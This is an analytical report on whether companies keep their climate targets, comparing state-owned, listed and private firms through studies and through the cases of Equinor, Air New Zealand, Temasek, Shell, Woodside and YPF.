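A new Harvard University database covers companies in the Russell 3000, an index of most listed American shares, from 2000 to 2024. Market Business News' *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* reports that 83 per cent of the companies that had announced an emissions target revised it before the target year. About 42 per cent of the revisions lowered the target's ambition, 15 per cent raised it and 44 per cent left it the same. The number of companies with a target fell 7 per cent, from 1,135 in 2023 to 1,056 in 2024.

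These percentages count revisions, and one company can make several, so they do not mean that 42 per cent of companies weakened their targets. They are still a useful baseline because the US government controls very few listed companies, so the figures mostly show how privately owned companies treat their own targets. If four in five state-owned companies were found to have revised a target early, that would be quite ordinary next to the American figure, however alarming it seemed alone. Companies outside the US may revise less, though, because American politics has at times been unusually hostile to climate policy.

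### Whether a target changes emissions

A company can keep its target without changing how it operates. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate Net Zero Targets*, tested whether emissions fall after a company adopts a long-term net zero target. They used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in two groups instead of their levels. Suppose that emissions fall from 100 to 94 at companies with a new target, and from 100 to 96 at similar companies without one. Emissions at the first group would probably have fallen by 4 anyway, so at most 2 of the 6 can be attributed to the target.

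Dietz and Hastreiter ran this comparison on about 1,500 companies from 2015 to 2023. They also ran it on a set of about 200 companies with better data, which measured emissions per unit of physical output, such as a tonne of steel. Emissions per dollar of revenue, by contrast, can fall simply because prices rise. They found little evidence of large or immediate cuts. Most estimates pointed to slightly lower emissions but were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

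Some management practices improved, mainly the more demanding ones and mainly among companies that adopted their targets early. The improvements often began before the company announced its target, which suggests that some companies made promises to match changes they had already started.

There has been little time to observe what companies do after adopting a net zero commitment, because only 34 companies in the sample had one in 2019, compared with 1,276 by 2024. Dietz and Hastreiter also point out that a company might reasonably wait for cheaper technology or clearer government policy before spending money on a 2050 target. From outside, such a company looks the same as one that never intended to act, so decoupling is very hard to establish from a long-term target alone. Researchers can check an interim target for 2030 within a few years, which may be why some companies prefer to drop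 it and keep the distant one.

### Listed and unlisted companies

Lang and colleagues found that 70 of the world's 100 largest listed companies had a net zero target in April 2024, compared with 40 of the 100 largest private companies. In October 2022 the figures were 69 and 32, so the gap narrowed from 37 companies to 30. Including less ambitious targets for cutting emissions, 82 of the listed companies and 52 of the private ones had a target in April 2024.

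Net Zero Tracker's *Privately-owned firms unprepared for incoming climate regulation* (2024) gives the results by location, and the fourth row of this table is calculated from them by subtraction.

| Headquarters | Listed companies with a net zero target | Private companies with a net zero target |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 28 of 43 (65%) | 11 of 50 (22%) |
| European Union and UK | 22 of 24 (92%) | 21 of 28 (75%) |
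| China | 5 of 17 (29%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Elsewhere | 15 of 16 (94%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| All | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

Location explains very little of the gap. If the private companies had been spread across these places like the listed ones, and the rate in each place had stayed the same, about 42 of them would have had a target instead of 40. Location therefore leaves 28 of the gap's 30 points unexplained.

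Size may explain more of the gap in net zero targets between listed and private companies. The 100 listed companies had a combined revenue of $18.1 trillion, more than three times that of the private ones. Comparing companies within the same industry does not remove the gap. It is even wider among fossil fuel companies, where 13 of the 17 listed companies had a net zero target and none of the 8 private ones did.

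Net Zero Tracker sometimes calls the listed companies "publicly-owned", meaning that investors can buy their shares on a stock exchange. A state-controlled company with traded shares, such as PetroChina, belongs in the listed group, so the comparison is not between state and private ownership.

Wholly state-owned companies appear to be in neither group. The largest high-emitting private company without a target was the commodity trader Trafigura, with revenue of $231 billion. PetroChina's unlisted parent, China National Petroleum Corporation, is much larger and would have ranked above Trafigura if the study had included it, since no private fossil fuel company in the study had a target. The OECD found that most of the world's biggest state-owned companies are unlisted, so the study leaves out the companies that would show how state ownership works without a stock exchange listing.

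### Why a listing may explain a state-owned company's target

Suppose the state sells 30 per cent of the shares in Norvik Power, the invented coal and gas company, on a stock exchange. The ministry has never asked for a climate target, but the new shareholders include foreign pension funds that do, and the exchange asks listed companies to describe their climate plans. Norvik's board then promises net zero by 2050. A researcher who compares Norvik with an unlisted private company that has no target might credit the government for a target that the investors and the exchange brought about.

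In early 2024, China's three main stock exchanges announced guidelines on climate and sustainability reporting for more than 400 companies, according to Lang and colleagues. The guidelines call for companies to report their targets, emissions (including scope 3), transition plans and use of carbon credits. They apply to a company because of its listing, regardless of who owns it.

If the state later bought the shares back, Norvik would no longer have pension funds as shareholders or have to follow the exchange's rules. Its target would then depend on a ministry that had never wanted one.

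A better test would compare a listed state-owned company with its unlisted parent, since both have the same ultimate owner and are usually in the same industry. If the subsidiary had a climate target but the parent did not, that would suggest the listing was responsible.

### Chinese state-owned companies

China allows a rough comparison of state and private ownership because the state controls many of its largest listed companies. In the 2024 comparison, 5 of the 17 Chinese listed companies had a net zero target, as did 4 of the 16 private ones, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. One more target among the private companies would have put them ahead. The listed companies had no clear lead, although a comparison of so few companies could easily miss a moderate difference.

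An older study by the Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, a research group in Beijing, was more favourable to state ownership. It examined 58 very large Chinese state-owned companies and concluded that they were generally ahead of private ones in planning for lower emissions. Fifty-one disclosed climate and emissions data, and more than half had taken some action to cut emissions, but only nine had announced a reduction target. These results come from Lavery's *Study of giant Chinese state-owned companies reveals they are moving faster*, which summarises a Reuters report on the study.

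The study dates from the early 2020s, when 2025 targets were still in the future, so it is evidence of how Chinese companies started, not of where they are now. More private Chinese companies have also set targets since then. Of the 16 in Net Zero Tracker's comparison, only 1 had a net zero target in 2022, compared with 4 in 2024.

Six of the state-owned companies had issued formal climate declarations. The power generators Huaneng, Huadian and Datang promised that their emissions would peak by 2025, which meant emissions could keep rising until then. The oil companies PetroChina and Sinopec and the steelmaker Baowu promised net zero by 2050, ten years before China's national target date of 2060, so obedience to national policy alone does not explain their pledges. Foreign investors and customers may have influenced the choice, at least at the two oil companies, which are listed.

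By 2026, 42 per cent of the Chinese listed companies that Net Zero Tracker follows had some kind of emissions target, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. These include private companies, so the increase cannot be combined directly with the earlier findings on the 58. But it fits the prediction that companies adopt and keep codes that suit their government's policy. China has a national climate target, and the share of companies with targets rose there while it slipped slightly over the same year in the United States, where the federal government had abandoned its own target.

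### Weak targets at state oil companies

Oil companies allow a closer comparison, because many of the largest state-controlled ones have listed shares and compete with private companies. Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies the financial risks of climate change, has ranked oil companies' emissions targets several times. TRENDS MENA, a Middle Eastern business news site, reported that in a ranking published after the 2022 edition, the American company ExxonMobil and five majority state-owned companies (Saudi Aramco, Petrobras, Sinopec, PetroChina and CNOOC) had the weakest targets.

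Other rankings also place state-owned companies near the bottom, but alongside some private ones. The edie article *Fossil fuel giants still undermining Paris Agreement despite net-zero pledges* reports a ranking of 25 companies in which Aramco was the weakest and Sinopec, PetroChina, Petrobras and ExxonMobil were also in the bottom five. TRENDS MENA's *No oil and gas majors aligned with climate targets* describes another in which Aramco, Petrobras and ExxonMobil all received a G, while ConocoPhillips, a private American company, received an H.

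State-owned companies are common near the bottom of these lists. But the Italian government is the dominant shareholder of Eni, the company edie singles out for praise, with about 30 per cent of the shares. A company's country seems to explain its rank at least as well as its ownership does. Companies from Saudi Arabia, China, Brazil and the United States rank lowest, whether or not a state controls them.

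Aramco ranked low because of how it set its targets. TRENDS MENA reported that it was the only company to limit them to assets it wholly owned and operated. It had also promised cuts only against a "business-as-usual" forecast, meaning the emissions it would expect if it made no special effort. A company that emits 100 units today and forecasts 150 for 2035 could keep a promise to come in 20 per cent below the forecast while emitting 120, a fifth more than today. A higher forecast would make the promise easier to keep.

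A company with a weak target has little need to weaken it later. A researcher who only counted how many targets survived would therefore rank Aramco's approach above that of a company that promised a deep cut and then postponed it by five years. For state oil companies, setting a weak target could be a more important way of avoiding a costly code than weakening a strong one later. Carbon Tracker's *Absolute Impact 2026* (2026), which extends the assessment to 30 companies, treats emissions targets as a guide to production plans, because a strong and credible target implies that a company will produce less oil and gas over time. A government that pays for its schools and army from oil revenue has a reason to stop its oil company from setting such a target.

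### Two joint pledges by oil companies

Companies have less freedom over the wording of a joint pledge because they all sign the same text. In oil and gas, such a pledge can achieve little without state-owned companies. Macao News (2026) reports an analysis of 2024 emissions in which 17 of the top 20 fossil fuel emitters were state-owned. Aramco accounted for 1.79 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than twice as much as ExxonMobil.

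The World Bank launched the older of the two pledges, Zero Routine Flaring by 2030, in 2015. Natural gas often comes out of the ground with oil, and routine flaring is the burning of this gas on site where there is no equipment to use or sell it. Flaring wastes fuel and emits carbon dioxide and some unburned methane. Companies that endorse the pledge agree to develop new oil fields without routine flaring, end it at their existing fields by 2030 and report their progress every year. Equinor and Aramco are among the state-controlled endorsers.

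The pledge for existing fields has a loophole. Companies promise to look for "economically viable" solutions, and viability depends heavily on governments. If a state keeps the domestic price of gas very low, a pipeline to collect the gas may never pay for itself. A state-owned company could go on flaring and argue that it had kept to the pledge's wording. The same government could make the pledge much easier to keep by raising the gas price or building the pipeline itself. Private operators in that country face the same price and also lack a pipeline, so the government may be partly responsible for their failures too.

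The Oil and Gas Decarbonization Charter dates from the UN climate conference in Dubai in December 2023. Its signatories aim to end routine flaring and cut methane emissions from oil and gas production to near zero by 2030, and to reach net zero emissions from their own operations by 2050. Aramco and ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, signed it along with private companies such as ExxonMobil.

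The charter leaves out the emissions from burning the oil and gas that its signatories sell, which are most of the total. A company can therefore keep the charter in full while increasing production every year. The charter suits the policy of an oil-exporting state, and the theory predicts that state-owned companies will keep such a code at least as well as private ones. Good compliance would then be weak evidence of whether the same companies would keep a code that required them to produce less.

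Neither pledge is legally binding. Potoski and Prakash would also expect free riders, because a company gets favourable publicity when it signs, but the expensive work comes later. Whether free riders gain in the long run depends on outsiders' ability to see the work, which they can do for flaring.

### Measuring flares by satellite

Gas flaring is one of the few kinds of corporate conduct that satellites can detect without the company's help. Satellites with infrared sensors pass over oil fields at night, when sunlight doesn't interfere with the readings. A flare is much hotter than a bush fire and stays in one place for months, so analysts can usually tell the two apart. They estimate how much heat the flare gives off and convert this into a volume of gas, using sites where they know the volume. They then divide the total for the year by the oil produced to get the amount of gas burned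 per barrel.

An analyst can compare the satellite estimate of a company's flaring with the company's own report. If the company claims to have halved its flaring but the satellite readings have hardly changed, the difference needs an explanation. Analysts can't check a company's claims this way with the Global Compact's membership register.

The satellite readings also have weaknesses. Clouds hide some flares, small flares are hard to measure, and satellites cannot distinguish routine flaring from the brief safety flaring that the pledge allows. A flare that goes out also looks like progress, even if the operator is letting the gas escape unburned. This is worse for the climate, because methane warms the atmosphere far more than the carbon dioxide produced by burning it. Detecting the escaped gas requires a separate methane measurement.

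It can also be difficult to decide which company is responsible for a flare. In many countries a national oil company owns most of a field while a foreign partner runs it, and the World Bank's pledge covers the fields that a company operates. A state-owned company could end routine flaring at all the fields it runs and still own a large share of others where it continues. Analysts would conclude that the company had kept its pledge if they assigned flares to operators, but not if they assigned them to owners.

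Even accurate flaring readings can't show whether a pledge worked without a comparison. Suppose a state-owned company signs the pledge and its flaring falls from 10 cubic metres of gas per barrel to 6, while a private company in the same country that did not sign goes from 10 to 7. Something other than the pledge, perhaps a new pipeline or a higher gas price, probably explains 3 of the 4 cubic metres. The remaining cubic metre might be due to the pledge, or the state-owned company might have signed because it already knew the pipeline would reach its fields first. To isolate the effect of ownership, a researcher would also have to compare state-owned signatories with private signatories that have similar fields and face the same gas prices.

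## Companies that revised climate pledges under a continuing state owner

Equinor, Air New Zealand and the Singaporean investor Temasek set climate targets for 2030. Equinor has since lowered or dropped several of its targets, Air New Zealand has withdrawn its target, and Temasek expects to miss its own. Each company was controlled by the same state throughout, so a sale or takeover cannot explain these outcomes.

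### How Equinor's targets shrank

Equinor, Norway's oil and gas company, published its first energy transition plan in 2022. PE Media Network's *Equinor lays out transition strategy* lists the main pledges. By 2030, Equinor would halve the emissions from its own operations, devote more than half of its yearly capital spending to renewables and low-carbon projects, and cut its "net carbon intensity" by 20 per cent. The cut in net carbon intensity would reach 40 per cent by 2035.

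Net carbon intensity is roughly the emissions from producing and using a company's energy, divided by the amount of energy it supplies. Suppose a company supplies 100 units of energy from oil, causing 100 tonnes of emissions. If it adds 25 units of emission-free wind power, it supplies 125 units for the same 100 tonnes, so its intensity falls by 20 per cent even though it sells as much oil as before. Equinor could therefore have met even its original 2030 target without producing less oil, but it would have needed a lot of clean energy.

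| Equinor's goal | Before 2025 | After the 2025 changes | After the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in net carbon intensity by 2030, from 2019 | 20% | 15–20% | 5–15% |
| Cut in net carbon intensity by 2035, from 2019 | 40% | 30–40% | 15–30% |
| Renewable capacity by 2030 | 12–16 gigawatts | 10–12 gigawatts | Dropped |
| Renewable and low-carbon share of capital spending by 2030 | Over 50% | Dropped | – |
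| Cut in emissions from own operations by 2030, from 2015 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Net zero | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 |

Equinor announced the first changes in February 2025, according to Argus Media's *Equinor scales back renewables plan* (2025). Its *Energy Transition Plan 2025* (2025), published in March, says the company "added a range" to its intensity goals. The top of each range was the old target, as in Volvo's revision.

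In February 2026 Equinor lowered both ranges again. It added a page with the new figures to the front of the 2025 plan and left the other pages unchanged, so the strategy chapter still contains the old figures.

The third round came in June 2026, when Equinor raised its forecast for oil and gas output and dropped its targets for renewable capacity and for transporting and storing 30 to 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035. Buli reports in *Equinor scraps renewable energy capacity target* that chief executive Anders Opedal told analysts it had been clear for several years that the company would miss the capacity target. "We never chased it either," he said, adding that the aim had always been a profitable business.

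Equinor's spending suggests that it did act on the target, although that remark implies the target was never tied to what the company did. Renewables and low-carbon projects took 4 per cent of its capital spending in 2020 and 16 per cent in 2024, or 27 per cent including the purchase of a tenth of the wind company Ørsted. The spending had little effect on what Equinor sells. ACT Initiative's *Equinor* (2025), an outside assessment, put the company's carbon intensity in 2024 only 2 per cent below its 2019 level. Equinor needs to cut it by just three more percentage points by 2030 to reach the bottom of its latest target range.

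Buli and Adomaitis report in *Equinor Scales Down Climate Ambitions* that Opedal blamed the first cuts on higher costs, supply chain problems and delays by the authorities. He also expected governments to spend more on defence, leaving less money for the energy transition.

### How Norway voted

At Equinor's 2023 annual meeting, the Norwegian ministry that manages the state's shares said it expected the company to set short- and long-term emissions targets in line with the Paris climate agreement, and to act on them. ACCR, an Australian group that presses companies on climate change, quotes the statement in *Shareholder resolution to Equinor on assessment of consistency of company strategy*. ACCR puts the ministry's holding at 67 per cent and that of Folketrygdfondet, a state-owned fund manager, at another 4 per cent.

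In May 2025 shareholders voted on the weakened plan. ACCR and two Nordic pension companies, Folksam and Sampension, filed a proposal asking the board to explain whether Equinor's planned growth in oil and gas production was consistent with the ministry's expectation. The ministry voted for the plan and against the proposal, according to ACCR's *Not stewardship but abdication* (2025). Equinor's *Minutes from the annual general meeting 2025* (2025) records that the plan passed and that all ten shareholder proposals failed.

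ACCR accuses the ministry of using its controlling stake to block the proposal. The ministry could have carried it, since its two-thirds of the shares is enough to win any ordinary vote. But only 19 per cent of non-state votes favoured it, so it would have failed even without the ministry's votes. Only 24 per cent of non-state votes opposed the plan, so it would have passed among private investors alone. The ministry therefore allowed a retreat that most other shareholders also accepted.

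The ministry could defend its vote on the plan as arm's-length ownership. The vote was advisory, and the board is responsible for strategy. Folketrygdfondet (2025) made this point in its comments on the plan, although it also said it wanted Equinor to be aligned with a net-zero society. Arm's-length ownership is a weaker defence of the vote on the proposal, because a board can explain how its strategy fits the owner's expectation and still have full power to decide that strategy. The OECD also recommends in its guidelines that state owners monitor whether companies meet their expectations.

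KLP, a Norwegian municipal pension provider, voted against the plan. Arild Skedsmo of KLP told the pensions magazine IPE that its position was quite similar to the state's published expectations. He found it unclear how the state would follow up on those expectations while fully supporting the board, and said that the state rarely votes against the board's recommendations. Nine months after the meeting, Equinor lowered its intensity targets again.

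The ministry does have competing expectations. As an owner, the Norwegian state also seeks the highest possible return over time "in a sustainable manner", and a minister who believed that offshore wind would lose money could support the plan on those grounds. The investors who filed the proposal disputed that Equinor's oil expansion was good for returns. They calculated that its oil and gas projects outside Norway had destroyed value, but the calculation is their own and they are campaigning on the issue.

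Jonas Gahr Støre was prime minister both when the ministry stated its expectation in 2023 and when it backed the weaker plan in 2025, so the vote did not follow a change of government. An owner can therefore keep the same written policy while its support for a particular target fades. A researcher who compared only ownership policies would miss this change.

### The target that Equinor kept

Equinor still promises that by 2030 it will halve emissions from the operations it runs, from their 2015 level. By the end of 2024 it had cut them by 34 per cent. It plans to achieve about 90 per cent of the promised reduction by cutting emissions and the rest by buying carbon credits, so it has to cut emissions by about 45 per cent in total, which means about 11 percentage points more in six years.

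Equinor attributes the fall in its emissions to electrification and efficiency at its oil and gas fields. Some of that work may have made financial sense without any pledge, because the company tests investments against an assumed carbon cost of $92 a tonne, rising to $118 after 2030. The target covers only sites that Equinor operates, so the emissions it counts would also fall if it handed a field to another company that kept producing in the same way.

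Equinor defends its choice of an intensity target by arguing that an absolute target for emissions from its customers' fuel could force it to close efficient installations and shift production to less responsible suppliers. The argument has some force if demand for oil stays the same. But it would also apply to Equinor's operational target, and the overall figure of 34 per cent does not show how much of the fall came from cleaner equipment and how much from fields that closed or changed owners.

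### Air New Zealand replaces a target with a forecast

Air New Zealand, which Argus Media's *Air New Zealand abandons 2030 emissions target* describes as state-controlled, pledged in 2022 to cut its emissions per unit of flying by 28.9 per cent between 2019 and 2030. The Science Based Targets initiative approved the target, which the aviation news site FlightGlobal says corresponded to a 16.3 per cent fall in total emissions. Meeting both figures would allow about 18 per cent more flying in 2030 than in 2019 (0.837 / 0.711 ≈ 1.18).

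Air New Zealand withdrew its climate target in July 2024 and left the Science Based Targets initiative. The company's *Air NZ withdraws from Science Based Targets initiative* (2024) gives three reasons: new aircraft might arrive late, alternative jet fuel was scarce and expensive, and the target depended on support from regulators and governments. Chair Therese Walsh said the company remained committed to net zero by 2050.

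These obstacles were real, and most airlines faced them. An airline that has to keep old planes longer will burn more fuel whoever owns it. Still, Air New Zealand could have kept the target and reported that it was behind. According to ABC News' *Air New Zealand scraps its 2030 carbon emissions target*, it was due to start reporting progress that financial year, which means it dropped the target before it had to publish the first result.

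In May 2025 Air New Zealand published what it calls "guidance" instead. It expected its net emissions from jet fuel to fall by 20 to 25 per cent between 2019 and 2030, and said it would update the figure every August (Air New Zealand, 2025). Unlike the 16.3 per cent in the old pledge, the new figure is net of carbon credits, so the higher percentage does not necessarily mean a larger cut in the airline's own emissions. If the airline emitted 100 units in 2019 and 84 in 2030, about what the old pledge required, buying credits for 6 units would bring its net emissions down to 78, a 22 per cent fall.

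The larger change is that guidance is a forecast, so Air New Zealand can lower the figure in August if fuel prices rise next year without breaking a commitment. A forecast gives managers no goal to meet, so the airline's target counts as dropped. A yearly forecast may well be more informative than a fixed target that everyone knows is out of reach. The airline says it could also raise the figure, and it now publishes more detail about 2030 than many companies with targets do.

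The withdrawal notice does not mention the government's view as a shareholder. It lists domestic policy support among the factors outside the airline's control. The airline does not make domestic policy, but the government, its controlling shareholder, does and could have subsidised alternative fuel or required its use.

The timing fits the prediction that state-owned companies revise their codes after a change of government. New Zealand's government had changed about eight months before Air New Zealand revised its climate pledge, and the new prime minister, Christopher Luxon, had run the airline until 2019. However, the aircraft delays would have happened under the old government too, and nothing in the airline's explanation suggests that ministers asked for the revision.

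### Temasek expects to miss its target

Temasek is an investment company wholly owned by Singapore's government, with a portfolio worth S$518 billion in March 2026. It counts its share of its companies' emissions as its own. If it owned 40 per cent of an airline, it would count 40 per cent of the emissions from that airline's operations and purchased energy.

Temasek aims to halve these emissions from their 2010 level, to 11 million tonnes, by 2030 and to reach net zero by 2050. In its *Sustainability Report 2026* (2026), it gives the latest total as 21 million tonnes, unchanged from the year before, and says it is "unlikely" to meet the 2030 target. The target implies a 2010 level of about 22 million tonnes, so emissions are only about 5 per cent below that level, although they have fallen by about 30 per cent since 2019. To meet the target, Temasek would have to cut emissions by nearly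 half in about four years.

Temasek's chief executive, Dilhan Pillay, had already said in May 2026 that the company would probably miss its 2030 emissions targets. Eco-Business' *Temasek cannot meet 2030 emissions targets, dragged by aviation, energy sectors* (2026) reports that he blamed two companies. Singapore Airlines, in which Temasek owns a majority stake, was adding flights while rivals cut theirs. Sembcorp, a Temasek-backed power company, was buying the Australian company Alinta Energy, which runs a coal-fired power station. Pillay said that as a shareholder he was pleased with the airline's growth, but he lamented the emissions that came with it.

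Temasek's case is hard to classify. It has kept its 2030 target in the narrow sense that the text has not changed. It has not decoupled either, because it announced at its own sustainability conference, four years before the target date, that its emissions are off course. Meyer and Rowan would expect an organisation in this position to hide the gap.

Its board is now reviewing the target, and the method of measurement may change. Franziska Zimmermann, who manages climate policy at Temasek, suggests in The Business Times' *Don't misinterpret Temasek as giving up on its net-zero ambition, say executives* that a portfolio's absolute emissions "may not be the most effective measure of progress". Her point has merit because a company that buys and sells businesses can change its total without changing anyone's emissions:

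- Temasek's first fall, of about 1 million tonnes, came mainly from Sembcorp's sale of its Indian coal power business, and critics objected to how the company accounted for it. Eco-Business' *Temasek sees its first reduction in portfolio emissions* (2024) reported the fall.
- In the year to March 2026, Sembcorp's earlier sale of a coal-fired plant in Chongqing lowered the total again.
- Temasek's share of Singapore Airlines' emissions also fell that year because its stake had shrunk, although the airline itself emitted more.
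- The Alinta purchase will have the opposite effect. The Australian coal plant will add to Temasek's total without emitting any more than it did under its previous owner.

Selling a coal plant can increase total emissions if the buyer runs it for longer than the seller would have. To find out whether this happened, a researcher would have to track the plant after the sale rather than the seller's portfolio.

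Temasek's main alternative measure, emissions divided by portfolio value, also has a weakness, since it can improve without any fall in emissions. It has improved by 62 per cent since 2010. In the latest year it fell from 57 to 50 tonnes per million Singapore dollars, while total emissions stayed at 21 million tonnes. The improvement came largely from higher asset prices. If Temasek replaced its absolute target with one based on this ratio, a rise in share prices could be enough to meet it.

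### Two layers of arm's-length ownership

Singapore's government has declined to get involved in Temasek's targets. In 2021 a member of parliament asked whether the government prescribed or audited 2030 emissions targets for companies owned by its investment entities. Lawrence Wong, then finance minister, answered that the government does not prescribe investment decisions and that the entities act independently on commercial grounds (Ministry of Finance, *Carbon Emission Targets for Companies Owned by Government Investment Entities*, 2021).

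A minister gave a similar answer about returns in January 2026, a few months before Temasek's announcement. Reuters' *Singapore will measure GIC, Temasek performance against mandates, not other funds* (2026) reports that the government judges Temasek on its long-term performance against its mandate and risk profile. The two answers show that the government had left the climate target to Temasek, although neither was a response to Temasek missing it.

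Temasek similarly says that its companies' own boards and managers make the business decisions, though it encourages them to cut emissions. After the Alinta purchase, Sembcorp said that it expected to miss its 2028 target for emissions per unit of electricity and its 2030 target for total emissions. It now has an emissions-intensity target for 2035 and still aims for net zero by 2050.

Singapore-based companies account for 89 per cent of Temasek's emissions, mostly from Sembcorp and Singapore Airlines. Temasek promised a reduction that depended mainly on decisions it left to those two companies' boards. The government left the promise to Temasek, and no one with the power to cut the emissions had promised the government to do so.

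### Shell and Woodside under private owners

Shell's targets used the same kind of intensity measure as Equinor's, and Shell weakened them before Equinor did. In March 2024 it changed its 2030 goal from a 20 per cent cut to a cut of 15 to 20 per cent, and dropped its goal of a 45 per cent cut by 2035. Gabbatiss reports in *Shell abandons 2035 emissions target and weakens 2030 goal* (2024) that Shell blamed uncertainty about the pace of the energy transition and planned to focus less on selling electricity. Tatlow found the change in small print on page 49 of the company's report.

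Equinor adopted the same 2030 range as Shell eleven months later, although it measures from 2019 and Shell from 2016. It was slower than Shell to retreat on 2035 and still has a target for that year. There is little reason to credit the Norwegian state for this, because the state backed the first cut to Equinor's targets. The 2035 target is also much weaker than it was, since a 15 per cent reduction would now satisfy it, compared with 40 per cent originally.

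Woodside, a private Australian oil and gas company, followed in 2026, dropping its scope 3 target and a plan to spend $5 billion on clean energy by 2030. OE Digital's *Woodside Energy Reports 7% First-Half Profit Increase* (2026) quotes chief executive Liz Westcott as saying the company had set these targets "in a different market context". She told Reuters that Woodside's American hydrogen project had too few customers. Like Equinor, Woodside kept its 2030 target for its own emissions.

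Woodside's history also weakens the idea that private investors would have protected Equinor's pledges better than the Norwegian state did. Woodside made its clean energy plans in 2021 under pressure from investors. In 2024, 57.8 per cent of the votes at its annual meeting went against its climate plan because shareholders thought it was doing too little, but two years later the company decided to reduce its climate efforts.

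### The cases compared

| Company | Controlling owner | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinor | Norwegian state | Halve emissions from own operations by 2030 | Kept |
| Equinor | Norwegian state | Cut net carbon intensity by 2030 and 2035 | Weakened in 2025 and 2026 |
| Equinor | Norwegian state | Over half of capital spending on renewables and low-carbon projects by 2030 | Dropped in 2025 |
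| Equinor | Norwegian state | 12–16 gigawatts of renewables by 2030 | Weakened in 2025, dropped in 2026 |
| Air New Zealand | New Zealand state | Cut emissions per unit of flying by 2030 | Dropped in 2024 |
| Temasek | Singapore state | Halve portfolio emissions by 2030 | Kept, but Temasek expects to miss it |
| Shell | Private | Cut net carbon intensity by 2030 | Weakened in 2024 |
| Shell | Private | Cut net carbon intensity by 2035 | Dropped in 2024 |
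| Woodside | Private | Cut own emissions by 2030 | Kept |
| Woodside | Private | Scope 3 target | Dropped in 2026 |

The type of target is a better predictor of whether a company keeps it than the type of owner is. Equinor and Woodside both kept targets for emissions from their own sites, which their engineers can reduce, but the oil companies retreated from targets that required them to sell different products. Air New Zealand's target covered its own fuel, but the airline depended on manufacturers for new planes and on suppliers for cleaner fuel.

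These cases show that a state owner does not always prevent a company from retreating from its climate pledges. They do not show how often state-owned companies retreat. The press is more likely to report a retreat than a kept target, so a list drawn from press reports would overstate the rate for any group of companies. Norway, New Zealand and Singapore are also wealthy. A government that struggles to supply enough electricity might have to press its power company to run coal plants that the company had promised to close, a conflict these three states did not face.

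Equinor, Shell and Woodside retreated from their climate pledges within about two and a half years of one another, under different owners and in different countries, and gave similar explanations. A common cause, such as poor returns on clean energy, is more likely than three separate failures of ownership. The companies' explanations are weaker evidence than the changes they made, because a chief executive who prefers oil to wind power has an incentive to blame the market.

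The state owner may still share the blame where government policy led a company to revise its pledge. Equinor, whose largest shareholder is the Norwegian state, and Air New Zealand, whose largest shareholder is the New Zealand state, both said that governments had given them too little support. The two states had subsidies, taxes and regulations to use, as well as votes at the annual meeting, although they could not lower the world price of wind turbines or prevent aircraft delivery delays.

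## What happened to pledges when a company changed owner

Equinor, Air New Zealand and Temasek each kept the same controlling owner throughout, so it is hard to tell how much that owner contributed to their retreats. A takeover makes the owner's influence easier to see, because the owner changes while the company's country, industry, most of its equipment and often its published promises stay the same.

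Takeovers did not quickly end the voluntary commitments of the oil company YPF or the power companies EDF and Uniper. YPF is still in the UN Global Compact, and EDF's climate targets became stricter. Uniper's became stricter at first and then weaker. At Royal Bank of Scotland, campaigners went to court to make the new owner impose environmental conditions, and the judgment records the owner's reasoning.

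### The same company under two owners

Takeovers often happen during a crisis, which can make any pledge harder to keep. Suppose a private power company spends 100 a year on clean energy, as it promised. Gas prices then soar, the company nearly fails and the state takes it over. Its clean energy spending falls to 40 in the year of the takeover and recovers to 90 two years later. The crisis explains most of both changes, but a researcher who compares the year before the takeover with the takeover year will conclude that state ownership cut spending by 60, and one who compares the takeover year with two years later will conclude that it raised spending by 50.

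Comparing the rescued company with private ones in the same industry only partly solves this problem, because the rescued company was in worse trouble than the others. The ideal comparison is a company that came equally close to failure without being rescued, but such a company may no longer exist.

The four takeovers also changed ownership in different ways.

| Company | Main owner before | Main owner after |
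|---|---|---|
| Royal Bank of Scotland | Private shareholders | British state, 70% by 2009 |
| YPF | Repsol, a private Spanish oil company | Argentine state, 51% from 2012 |
| Uniper | Fortum, an energy company controlled by the Finnish state | German state, about 99% since 2022 |
| EDF | French state, about 84% | French state, 100% since 2023 |

Only Royal Bank of Scotland and YPF moved from private to state control. Uniper passed from one state's control to another's, and EDF lost its outside shareholders.

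### Sales of state companies

Statistical studies of ownership changes have larger samples, but they mostly cover governments selling companies. *Is privatization a socially responsible reform?* (Boubakri, Guedhami and colleagues, 2019) found that privatised companies from 41 countries did better on corporate social responsibility, on average, than other listed companies between 2002 and 2014. It also links better corporate social responsibility to higher company valuations and cheaper capital from shareholders.

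The study compares privatised companies with other companies, not with themselves before the sale, so it does not show that private owners make companies more responsible or that a state takeover would undo any improvement. The privatised companies' advantage could be a legacy of state ownership, which would fit Hsu and colleagues' finding that state-owned companies have slightly higher environmental ratings.

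Some governments also keep a stake in the companies they sell. Boubakri and colleagues found that responsibility varied with the size of that stake, but not in a straight line. They attribute the pattern to the balance between the government's political aims and private owners' interest in profit. Selling another 10 per cent of the shares could therefore affect a company that is 60 per cent state-owned differently from one that is 20 per cent state-owned.

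Research on privatised Chinese companies gives some support to the idea that state ownership has a lasting influence. *Does privatization matter for corporate social responsibility?* (2021) attributes the companies' social activities mainly to political connections and significant government control over their decisions. *How government withdrawal affects corporate social performance?* predicts that companies will reduce these activities as the state's influence fades, because they hire more market-oriented managers and focus more on profit.

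These results also may not apply in reverse, when governments take companies over, because governments choose which companies to sell and which to take over for different reasons. *Ownership Change* (2013), a study of profitability, found statistically significant selection bias among privatised firms. Investors usually want a company in reasonable health, whereas governments rescue failing companies.

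Nationalisation and privatisation need not have opposite effects on pledges, even at the same company. A newly nationalised company still has the compliance staff, auditors and published targets from its private years, and the responsible minister may take little interest in them at first. Its record in the first year or two may therefore reflect the old owner more than the state.

### YPF and the Global Compact

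YPF, Argentina's largest oil company, joined the Compact in October 2005, when Repsol controlled it. In 2012 Argentina's government expropriated 51 per cent of the shares from Repsol, which it accused of investing too little in oil and gas production. YPF was a working company, so the threat of bankruptcy does not complicate a comparison of its pledges before and after the takeover, as it does for rescued companies.

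YPF's UN Global Compact entry shows that the company asked for more time in August 2012 and filed its report in December. It may simply have needed the extra months because its management had just changed.

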